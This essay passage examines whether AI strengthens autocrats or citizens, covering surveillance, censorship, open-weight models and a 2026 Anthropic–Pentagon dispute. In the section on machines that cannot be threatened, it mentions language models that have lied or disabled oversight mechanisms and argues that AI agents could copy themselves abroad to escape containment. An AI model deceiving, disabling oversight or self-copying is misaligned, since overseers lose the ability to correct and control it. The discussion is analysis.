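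AI weakens part of Hayek's argument. A central computer can now handle far more information than any planning office could, and sensors and phones record many details that used to exist only in someone's head. But some of the knowledge in a market doesn't exist until people act. A baker learns whether a town wants a second bakery by opening one and risking her own money. A planner could run similar experiments, but he would need some way to make managers close the ones that failed, and more computing power doesn't give managers a reason to do that.

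Harari's medical example avoids most of this difficulty, because a genome is the same whoever stores it. His argument is therefore stronger for research that uses large sets of stable facts than for managing an economy. Even in AI, data has not been decisive so far. In early 2026 Amodei ranked China second to the United States in AI capabilities and considered chips the main bottleneck.

A dictator also has trouble learning people's political views, because people who expect the government to read their messages stop writing what they think. Their fear helps him by silencing opponents, but it makes his data worse. He could get honest data by watching people secretly, but then surveillance would not frighten them. Harari imagines a way around this in which North Koreans wear bracelets that detect anger when they see a picture of Kim Jong Un. However, the government could not tell from anger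 alone what someone intended to do.

*The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the Stasi, despite its enormous powers, neither adequately predicted the revolution nor suppressed it. The Stasi shared the Communist Party's ideological assumptions and gave the leadership a distorted picture of society, which encouraged the party to resist reform. Even during the revolution, it believed that presenting party policy more vigorously could resolve the discontent. An AI system might avoid this error if its designers let it report bad news, but officials who fear their leader have good reason to design it not to.

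### What its proponents expect

Dafoe listed "robust totalitarianism" as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In his account, lie detection, manipulation, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders. Democracies could then slide into totalitarian rule, and the new rulers could consolidate their hold. In an interview that year, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that a full system to monitor the public, pick out potential opponents and persuade them would not be very hard to build even with the AI of the time. He said a large state would mainly need the will to do it and a public that failed to defend itself.

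The political scientist Ian Bremmer (2025), in *Can democracy survive AI?*, reached a similar conclusion by revising his own theory. About twenty years earlier, he had drawn a J-shaped curve relating a country's openness to its stability. Closed dictatorships were fairly stable, open democracies were more stable, and countries in between were the most likely to break down. Bremmer argues that the early internet helped open systems, but that power then moved to the governments and companies that controlled the most data.

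Bremmer expects AI at first to make both very closed and very open countries more fragile. Later, as a few organisations gain control of the best models, the J curve could reverse, making closed countries the most stable. He predicts that China would use AI for repression and the United States would drift towards rule by a small group of technology magnates. He presents this as a scenario and supports it with examples such as Hungary and Turkey, whose governments muzzled the press and politicised the courts. They did so with little help from AI, so the examples show that democracy can decline, but not that AI will speed up the decline.

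Bremmer's solution is open-source AI, which anyone can run and modify. He mentions Taiwanese engineers and activists who are building a civic model on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a security service can download an open model as easily as an activist can, and could use it to read a population's messages without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut it off. So while open models would stop a few companies from controlling AI, they would not stop governments from using it for surveillance.

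In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy in the way he expected it to improve health. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in AI by securing the supply chain and limiting rivals' access to chips. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. If this worked, he thought AI might favour democracy everywhere, partly because autocrats could no longer block free information.

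Amodei says more about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He fears surveillance, propaganda, autonomous weapons and AI advice on how to seize power. He suggests that a sufficiently capable system could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. A balance of power between countries would not remove this danger, because each government could still use its AI against its own people.

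He worries most about China, and second about democracies with advanced AI. Democracies' safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on the public rely partly on the need for many people to cooperate, and AI tools need few operators. He also doubts that American law is ready, because the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could use those recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would therefore ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda within democracies outright, while allowing them to use AI against autocracies.

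Amodei has a commercial interest in some of this advice. Restrictions on chips would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and critics cited by The Decoder, a technology news site, accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The site also notes that Anthropic has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. This interest is a reason to examine his chip proposals closely, but it does not explain his warning about democracies, which, if heeded, would restrict his own customers.

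### Surveillance that free societies might choose

Most of these writers assume that rulers impose surveillance on an unwilling public. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes circumstances in which the public might want it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from common materials.

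Ordinary policing could not cope with such a weapon. If one person in ten million wanted to use it, about 800 people in a world of 8 billion would want to. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss eight, and could punish those eight only after they had destroyed cities. Bostrom concludes that a vulnerable world would need far more preventive policing, and stronger global governance to deal with states that refused to cooperate.

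Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", which everyone would wear and which would transmit sound and video so that the authorities could intervene before an attack. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an article posted to a mailing list, reports his estimate that tags at $140 each would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. Bostrom does not argue that governments should introduce them now. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising the hypothesis, its author accepted that Bostrom had given one reason for surveillance, to be weighed against others, rather than a final verdict. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

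*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technological development need not continue regardless of the danger. The rarity of such people helps only if the weapon is hard to make, since 800 people are already very few. The point about technological development is more promising, because a society that foresaw a black ball could stop the research or restrict the materials.

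Another reply is that surveillance could be as bad as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. A system able to find every would-be bomber could also find every strike organiser, and a government that used it this way might be very hard to remove. Harsh surveillance could also make more people want to destroy their society. Bostrom accepts that surveillance has serious dangers, so the disagreement is largely about which catastrophe is more likely.

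Cryptography might reduce the conflict between safety and privacy. Dafoe points to methods that let a computer search encrypted data for evidence of a crime without revealing the rest to anyone. The police could learn that someone had ordered bomb ingredients without reading his messages to his wife. This would protect people from curious officials, but a ruler who controlled the search terms could use the system to find people planning protests. Courts or a legislature would have to control what it searched for.

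Amodei shares part of Bostrom's fear. He worries about biological attacks because a disease can spread by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach a whole population quickly. Yet he relies on preventive safeguards and rejects domestic mass surveillance. This is reasonable as long as a dangerous technology depends on something scarce, such as an advanced AI model or specialised equipment, because a government can then regulate a few suppliers and leave everyone else alone. If a weapon needed only common materials and widely known techniques, there would be no small group of suppliers to regulate, and Bostrom's case for watching everyone would be much harder to answer.

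## The view that AI strengthens citizens and weakens autocrats

Optimists expect AI to strengthen citizens, because software that can read a whole country's letters for its government can also read government files for citizens. Some also make a logically independent claim, that autocrats will gain less from AI than they hope because frightened people and officials will give it false data.

### Expertise for people who cannot pay for it

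A tenant facing eviction usually knows less law than her landlord's solicitor, and a village that opposes a mine can't hire the geologists who work for the mining company. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe AI as magnifying the power of whoever uses it, mainly by changing the speed, scale, scope and sophistication of things people already do. Schneier and Sanders want publicly funded models, so that citizens who use AI don't have to rely on a few companies.

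*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which Sharoff argues that public debate favours people who already know the right vocabulary. AI can help those who don't by putting official language into plain words and turning their accounts of daily life into clear arguments. Sharoff warns that it may also supply false information, which could cause the tenant to lose her case.

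AI can also draft laws. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) predicts that this will make citizens' initiatives, in which voters propose a measure, cheaper and more frequent. It also warns that automated persuasion could weaken the public discussion that gives such votes their legitimacy.

AI might do some of the work of independent organisations in countries where the government has crushed them. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, suggested this to Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* People who could never have sorted through millions of official documents could use AI to find evidence of corruption or grounds for suing a local government, without having to meet in person.

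The saving could be very large. A million pages of 500 words each are about 667 million tokens, which would cost about $670 to process at the price assumed earlier for reading a country's messages. One person reading eight hours a day would take more than eleven years to read them.

But AI's ability to read documents quickly helps only people who can get the documents. A government can order a phone company to hand over messages, while citizens can force a ministry to hand over its files only if the law and the courts support them. Citizens will therefore probably gain most in countries that are already fairly open. Elsewhere, investigators depend on leaks and on whatever officials publish for other reasons, and officials can stop publishing it.

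### Models that nobody can recall

Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026) argues that China will find it hard to control chatbots. Its internet filter, the Great Firewall, works at chokepoints such as websites and search results, but a chatbot can discuss forbidden ideas in a private conversation. However, if the model runs on a company's servers, the company can record every question and the government can demand the record.

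A government can also block a foreign service, as China blocks ChatGPT. Roberts thinks AI has made censorship easier for now, because most people get their answers from a few models, much as they once got their news from a few television channels.

Open-weight models offer a way around this. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model without sending questions to a company. Once thousands of people have copies, neither the developer nor a government can easily withdraw the model. Users can also retrain it to discuss subjects its developer trained it to avoid. Jennifer Pan, who also studies Chinese political communication and took part in the same interview, thinks it is good that Chinese developers publish their weights, because closed models would leave users dependent on companies that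 obey the government.

Activists still have to choose between open and closed models, and both have drawbacks. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that many widely used open models come from firms in authoritarian countries, and that outsiders can't easily check them for hidden constraints. The leading American companies often keep their best models closed, so activists who use those models have to send sensitive data to a remote server, and the company may raise the price or end access.

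Publishing weights is also a weaker check on power than it appears. It can't be undone, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the next model. If developers stopped publishing weights, citizens would keep their old models while governments and large firms moved on to better ones.

### Technology that favours defence

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that free and decentralised societies do better where defence is easier than attack. Switzerland's mountains, for example, made it hard to conquer. Buterin proposes speeding up the technologies that would give other places a similar advantage. He calls this approach "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defensive or decentralised.

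His examples include secure software, better ventilation against airborne disease, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a single fact, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else. The approach partly answers Bostrom's case for watching everyone. If buildings could filter a dangerous virus out of the air, governments would have less reason to monitor each person who might release one.

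However, many tools serve both attack and defence. A program that finds security flaws helps a company to fix them and a spy agency to exploit them. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, an Oxford proposal, calls for AI researchers to work more on privacy, models whose reasoning people can inspect, and tools that help users resist. It argues that even small defensive gains matter because authoritarian actors already have a "power surplus".

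Defence protects people from each other and from the state, but doesn't help them act together. *Plurality* (2024), a book by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, the economist Glen Weyl and many collaborators, argues for technology that helps people cooperate across their differences, and against a central AI system that plans for everyone.

One tool they favour is Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own but cannot reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100. One statement has 850 supporters in the large group and 10 in the small one, while a second has 600 and 70. The first would win a simple count by 860 to 670. Polis, roughly speaking, multiplies the shares of each group that support a statement. The first statement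 then scores 0.94 × 0.10, or 0.09, and the second scores 0.67 × 0.70, or 0.47, so the second ranks higher.

Such a tool works only if the government is willing to listen, as Taiwan's sometimes was. In an autocracy, the police would find it very useful to know which complaints unite otherwise hostile groups.

### When the other side has more computers

One objection is that governments and large firms will use the same tools with far more computing power. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who are otherwise sceptical about AI's value to dictators, call this imbalance a central obstacle for dissidents.

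How much an advantage in computing power matters depends on the task. For some tasks, AI help only has to be good enough, and more computing power adds little. Once a tenant has found the clause that makes her eviction unlawful, a landlord with a model a hundred times larger can't change what the clause says. Nor can a larger model undo the discovery that an invoice was forged or a contract mistranslated.

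In a direct contest, the side with more resources keeps its advantage. A government that can run a million automated accounts may drown out a campaign that runs a hundred, and an agency that searches for software flaws all day will find more than a volunteer does. A tenant who knows which clause in a lease protects them also needs a judge who will apply it. So AI may narrow the gap in knowledge between citizens and large organisations much more than the gap in power.

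### The dictator's information problem

People who fear their government hide their opinions from it, and the other half of the optimists' case builds on this problem. Some autocracies try to get around it with secret opinion polls or petitions.

Officials hide things too, because their careers depend on the figures they report. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace tested this in *Juking the Stats* by comparing Chinese provinces' reported economic growth with growth in electricity use, which attracts less attention. The gap widened in years when the leadership changed, as one would expect if officials exaggerated when it mattered most to their careers.

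*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace 2022) argues that machine learning will make such problems worse. In its account, every government depends on feedback, which elections, newspapers and opposition parties supply in democracies, though often badly. Autocrats who try to use AI to learn what people want without these institutions still get their data from the same frightened people and ambitious officials.

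Errors can also reinforce themselves. Suppose the police train a system on arrest records to predict who will become a dissident. The system will flag groups the police already distrust. The police will then arrest more people from those groups, and the new arrests will seem to prove the system right. This can happen in democracies too, but there the people affected can protest, sue or talk to a journalist.

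A ruler could badly misread his country if a model estimated his support by counting everyone who does not complain online as a supporter.

| | Real support | Unhappy people who complain | Complaints per 1,000 people | Support the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 1 in 20 | 20 | 98% |
| Later, with the same fear | 40% | 1 in 20 | 30 | 97% |
| Later, with greater fear | 40% | 1 in 40 | 15 | 98.5% |

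If fear stays the same, a collapse in support looks like a loss of one point. If fear also grows, the ruler appears to have become more popular. Collecting ten times as many posts would only make him more confident in the same wrong answer. He could correct it if he knew what share of unhappy people stayed silent, but those people are hiding their unhappiness from him.

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell admits that the earlier article's claims were plausible but untested. That earlier article also calls misinformed dictators "more dangerous" in its subtitle, and suggests that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and his own army.

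### Testing the authoritarian data problem

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested a narrower version of the argument. If people avoid writing anything forbidden, censors have few examples with which to train an AI system to recognise it. Yang calls this the authoritarian data problem. According to Farrell, Yang scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo, using a model from a Chinese social media company.

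Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises, when people start to say things the system has rarely seen. More data of the same kind hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, improved accuracy significantly.

Free countries may therefore be helping autocrats to censor. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, add that censorship in autocracies also affects AI built in democracies, because data flow in both directions. Their earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publication. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, reports that Baidu Baike has 27 million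 entries and Chinese Wikipedia has 1.3 million, which gives developers a strong reason to use Baidu Baike even though it is censored.

Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. These represent a word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The two sets of embeddings linked concepts such as democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives. A program built on the Chinese encyclopedia can therefore reproduce official attitudes even if nobody instructs it to.

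In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) doubts that foreign data can fully solve the censors' problem, because people inside China use puns and code words that are rare abroad. He advises Chinese speakers on Western platforms to write plainly so that the censors don't learn this slang from their posts. Human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases.

Yet one of Law's own examples shows how quickly censors can respond to something new. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. A user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality, but it never arrived.

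Newer AI may also weaken Yang's result. The classifiers he studied learn from labelled examples, but a large language model has already learned from a great deal of uncensored foreign text. An officer who hears a new slogan can describe it in a sentence and tell the model to look for it. Somebody must still notice the slogan first, so protesters would probably still have some time in a crisis, though perhaps hours instead of days.

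A censor may not need to judge every post correctly either. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, found that automated and human censors in China made notably different decisions. They concluded that the automated system's main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A system that misjudges a post could still help the police identify the person who wrote it.

### Cameras instead of reports

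Wallace's study also suggests how a ruler might avoid being misled by false reports. Electricity use exposed the exaggerated growth figures because it was measured separately and officials had less reason to falsify it. China's leaders want to see events directly, without relying on officials who play down riots and overstate successes. The country now has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people, according to *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025). Weber also describes two regional data-sharing schemes, around Beijing and Shanghai, that together cover more than a fifth of the population.

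This is the best answer to Farrell and colleagues, and it works well for physical facts. A camera can show that a factory has closed or that a crowd has gathered, whatever the mayor says. It is less good at showing why the crowd gathered. In 2024, tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, smiling and carrying national flags. Weber writes that the authorities could watch the rides for weeks and were still shocked.

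Officials also operate many of the systems that are supposed to bypass them. During a bank scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' COVID health codes red, which kept them from travelling to protest. The code was meant to show infection risk, so it gave false information about the depositors. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* adds that the Communist Party's control still rests on neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations. These people can keep telling their superiors what they want to hear.

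Better information could even reduce support for central leaders. They have long tolerated complaints about local officials, which divert anger away from the central government. Weber expects that anger to become harder to divert if people believe that Beijing can see everything, because they will ask why it does nothing about their grievances.

But a ruler may not need accurate information to survive. The Communist Party has governed China since 1949 despite disastrous mistakes. The data problem makes bad decisions and unpleasant surprises more likely, but a government with a loyal army can survive many of them.

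### Machines that cannot be threatened

Autocrats might also have trouble controlling AI itself. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states govern people through fear and loyalty. An AI agent feels neither, and it can copy itself or move to a server in another country, so the police can't imprison it or force it to confess.

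An AI system's owner can still control it in other ways, though, by retraining it, restricting its access or switching it off. A system with no loyalty to the leader would also have none to the protesters. Veitch's argument works only if AI agents become hard to contain. Weber considers that possible, noting that some language models have already lied or disabled oversight mechanisms. But democracies would then have the same problem, as Veitch accepts, and citizens would not necessarily gain any of the power their rulers lost.

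Veitch also expects AI to leave authoritarian governments with more unemployed and disaffected citizens. Governments that justify their rule by economic growth would then have to manage people who had not shared in it. But if the structural view is right, those people would have less power to act on their anger.

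## The view that institutions decide, and how democracies use AI

Some writers think AI has no political tendency of its own, and that its effect depends on who controls it and who can stop them. In this general form the view is hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any outcome to good or bad institutions. It becomes testable once they name the institutions they rely on, because democracies already use AI and some of those institutions have tried to restrain it.

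### Whether machines have politics

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described two ways a technology can be political. Some technologies can support several patterns of power, depending on how people design them. A planner can lay out roads to connect a poor district to jobs or to cut it off. Other technologies almost require a particular pattern. A nuclear power station needs experts to run it and guards to protect it, whatever kind of government built it.

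The philosopher Mathias Risse thinks AI can greatly strengthen democracy, but only if people make the effort to design it for that purpose. He also points out that democracy has always relied on devices. Ancient Athens used a stone allotment machine to help fill its council and juries with randomly chosen citizens. In 1856, Victoria, in Australia, introduced ballots that officials printed and voters marked in secret, so politicians could no longer check whether the men they bribed had voted as agreed. When American states adopted this ballot, it also made voting harder for people who could not read. The states could have avoided this by printing party symbols on the ballot, as the parties had done on their own.

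AI belongs partly to each group. The comparison with roads suits small models well, since anyone with a good computer can run one. Leading models are closer to Winner's power station, because training one takes so many chips that only a few companies and governments can afford it, which gives them power over everyone who depends on the model.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument about prosperity in *Power and Progress* (2023). In 1191 a dean named Herbert built a windmill near Bury St Edmunds, and the local abbot, who controlled milling there, ordered it demolished. The windmill saved labour, but the abbot decided who could profit from it. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, most British workers gained little from the first decades of the Industrial Revolution, and did much better only after they organised and won political rights. The two economists want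 governments and unions to steer AI towards tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them.

This remedy relies on unions, which have little power over employers who no longer need workers, so the institutional view depends more on the structural one than it first appears to.

### A corridor between two dangers

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that countries are free within a narrow band where the power of the state and the power of society are roughly equal. Society's power is people's ability to organise and hold rulers to account. They call the state in this band a "shackled Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. A state much stronger than society becomes a despotic Leviathan. Where the state is much weaker, the Leviathan is absent, and nobody can reliably settle disputes or protect people from violence. They also describe a "paper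 Leviathan", which has the offices and uniforms of a state but little capacity to do anything.

A country stays in the corridor only if the state and society both keep growing stronger. When a state gains the power to tax incomes, for example, society needs a new check, such as a parliament that approves the budget. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

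*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to score the power of state and society in several countries over time. Britain stayed inside the corridor, while China left it after 1949 and Iran after 1979. The Democratic Republic of Congo, the book's example of an absent Leviathan, ended with about 3.2 for both. Colombia, its example of a paper Leviathan, had 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society.

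These results mostly agree with the book, but they give it little independent support because the model may have learned from the book or its reviews. The paper's historical account is also unreliable in places. For example, it describes state power in Congo as rising under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu took power in 1965.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Surveillance could make the state despotic, or companies and other groups could become so capable that people stop respecting the state's authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance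 in the Age of AGI* compares liberal democracies to a person on a high wire and new technologies to gusts of wind.

Bullock and colleagues expect these changes to happen through individual decisions, the structure of government agencies, and the ways the public influences government. An official who decides on welfare benefits may excuse a missed deadline because the applicant was in hospital. Software would apply the rule to everyone equally, but the state would lose an employee who could use judgement or refuse an unjust order. If software handled all the cases, the few people who maintained it could change how the state treated millions by editing one rule. AI could also help officials understand what the public wants, or overwhelm them with machine-written letters.

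To keep the balance, Bullock and colleagues recommend technical protections for privacy, human oversight of automated decisions, and rules that governments can adapt as AI changes. But a remedy for one danger can make the other worse. Strict limits on the state's use of AI would protect people from a despotic Leviathan, but the state could fall behind private groups if they faced no such limits. The corridor model also has no measure of how close a country is to either edge.

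Government agencies can also be slow to act on AI output. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose software flagged firms as fraudulent. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings. Such bureaucratic inertia would also hold back a surveillance programme, but it is a poor safeguard.

### Whether competition leaves a choice

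Institutions can restrain a technology for long only if countries that restrain it can survive beside countries that don't. Dafoe raised this problem in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, after becoming director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology. This is his reply to an old argument against technological determinism, which holds that technology "merely opens the door" and people are free not to go through it.

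He thinks the answer depends on the scale of the study. Historians who study a single invention find people with ideas and interests making choices, while those who study centuries find the same technologies spreading almost everywhere. Both can be right, because a community may choose freely for years before a stronger neighbour makes its choice too hard to sustain. Fear of falling behind can be enough to force the change, even without an invasion.

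Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who largely gave up firearms for about two centuries. In his account, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to come back with more ships. Within about fifteen years Japan had a new government that set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe also describes Britain's early electricity system, whose small local power plants suited the country's preference for local control until the pressures of war made them too costly.

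Japan also shows that a sheltered country can hold out for a long time. It kept its choice for two centuries because it was hard to invade, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Competition rewards strength, and strength does not always require closed government. In the age of mass armies, competition gave rulers a reason to extend the vote. Japan's modernisers introduced an elected lower house in 1890, although only about 1 per cent of the population could vote for it.

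Dafoe's argument is therefore much stronger for military AI than for domestic surveillance. An army that refuses autonomous weapons may lose to one that has them, but no foreign rival gains an advantage when police don't scan faces at demonstrations. If he is right, limits on domestic surveillance should last longer than limits on military AI.

### A defence of existing institutions

Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* that markets and democratic government remain the best system for the far future, even one with AI far beyond today's and colonies in space. Many writers who worry about advanced AI think instead that avoiding disaster will require radically new institutions. Goldstein and Salib compare these writers to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry was concentrating wealth and holding down wages, and predicted a crisis. Democracies responded with welfare states,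 wages rose, and the crisis he predicted did not come. Goldstein and Salib think today's pessimists also underestimate how far institutions can adapt.

Goldstein and Salib argue that leaders who need more supporters to stay in power have more reason to provide public goods. Suppose a government has 100 to spend in a country of 1,000 people. It can divide the money among the supporters it needs, or build a water system worth 1 to every resident. A dictator who needs 10 supporters can give each of them 10, so they prefer the cash. A president who needs 501 voters could give each only about 0.2, so she builds the water system. They see no reason why AI or a larger population would change this calculation.

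Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it corrects mistakes. Voters don't have to know which policy is best, only that things are going badly and that they can remove the people in charge. This would matter even more if dictators could live for centuries. For the same reason, Goldstein and Salib doubt that one set of rulers or values will become permanent. They think that would require a single institution with uncontested military and economic power, which regular elections and the separation of powers exist to prevent.

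Some pessimists expect a government that depends on taxes from AI to neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. Goldstein and Salib reply that an oil state owns its oil, while private citizens would own the AI and could refuse to pay taxes. Even if one company owned all of it, the majority could vote to tax the company heavily and share out the money.

These arguments explain why an elected government would look after its people, but they explain less well why it would go on being elected. The president in the example needs 501 voters only because officials will count the votes honestly and the army will accept the result. A company or leader that controlled most AI might prevent the vote rather than risk losing it. Elections and the separation of powers can stop anyone from gaining that much control, but only if they still work when someone tries.

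Goldstein and Salib accept that these institutions may need radical changes. If every AI agent had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could decide an election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that only follow their owners' orders, or limiting AI votes to a set share of the total.

### Six systems in six countries

If institutions decide how governments use AI, the systems democracies run should differ from those autocracies run. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) expected to find large differences when they examined six systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*.

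| System | Country | Use | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates | Still expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Pick out suspects in the street | Still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | City officials ended it |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommended military targets in Gaza | Reportedly no longer in use |
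| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Flags people in Xinjiang as security threats | Still expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Takes payment by face on the Moscow metro | Still expanding |

They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement, testing and launch to its current state. They used audits, procurement notices, official statements and investigative reports, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. At each stage they looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as punishing people before they have done anything or having safeguards that are not applied in practice.

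They found such features in every country, with no clear division between democracies and autocracies. By 2022, Moscow police had detained 141 people for protesting, using the metro's cameras to identify them, and some former protesters reported arrests just before public holidays. In the United States, police must record why they search Flock's data, but many give reasons so vague that an auditor could not detect misuse. Israeli analysts had to check Lavender's recommendations against international law, yet reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

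This is good evidence that living in a democracy does not by itself protect people from such systems, but much weaker evidence that institutions make no difference, because Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left the study of features that restrain it to later research. They also compared a welfare check with a system for selecting bombing targets, without adjusting for scale or purpose.

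Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck is the best case for the institutional view. In tests, it was more likely to wrongly flag foreigners and people with non-Western nationalities. The city worked with outside evaluators, published the results of the pilot, and ended the project after a series of bias audits. But an audit doesn't fix a problem unless somebody with authority acts on it. Outside evaluators also examined Britain's facial recognition vans and reported that officers had wide discretion over how to use them, yet police kept expanding their use. Britain had no specific law on facial recognition, only a patchwork of recommendations.

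### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The United States is a harder test, because its government has expanded surveillance of immigrants while the country's democracy scores have fallen. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by photographing their faces. According to a government document that came out later that year, people could not decline a scan. Members of Congress objected, but Congress had passed no law on police use of facial recognition. The press coverage did not stop the scans, which continued in 2026.

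Courts did more to limit linked databases. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE, and in November a federal judge in Washington suspended the policy as unlawful. Congress had tightened the confidentiality of tax records in 1976, after the Watergate scandal, so the judge had a specific law to apply. In August 2025 a judge in California stopped ICE from using Medicaid health insurance data from 20 states, but in December he let it use basic details such as addresses. The courts slowed and narrowed the sharing but did not end it, and litigation over both kinds of data continued into 2026.

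State legislatures have also tried to limit what federal agents can learn from number-plate cameras, which Flock operates in more than 6,000 cities. But businesses and residents' associations own much of the data, and Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing between them and the police gives federal agencies a way around state laws. Thousands of separate camera owners are harder for a legislature to regulate than a police department, and Flock cannot detect when a user abuses the system.

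### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei had called for a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and his company, Anthropic, tried to impose one by contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

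In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. It defended the one on data about Americans by arguing that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with such data, and the one on autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first treated the company as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable. On 27 February, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency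 to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth applied the label and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to support. Officials had also continued to negotiate a contract with the company they had just called a threat. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

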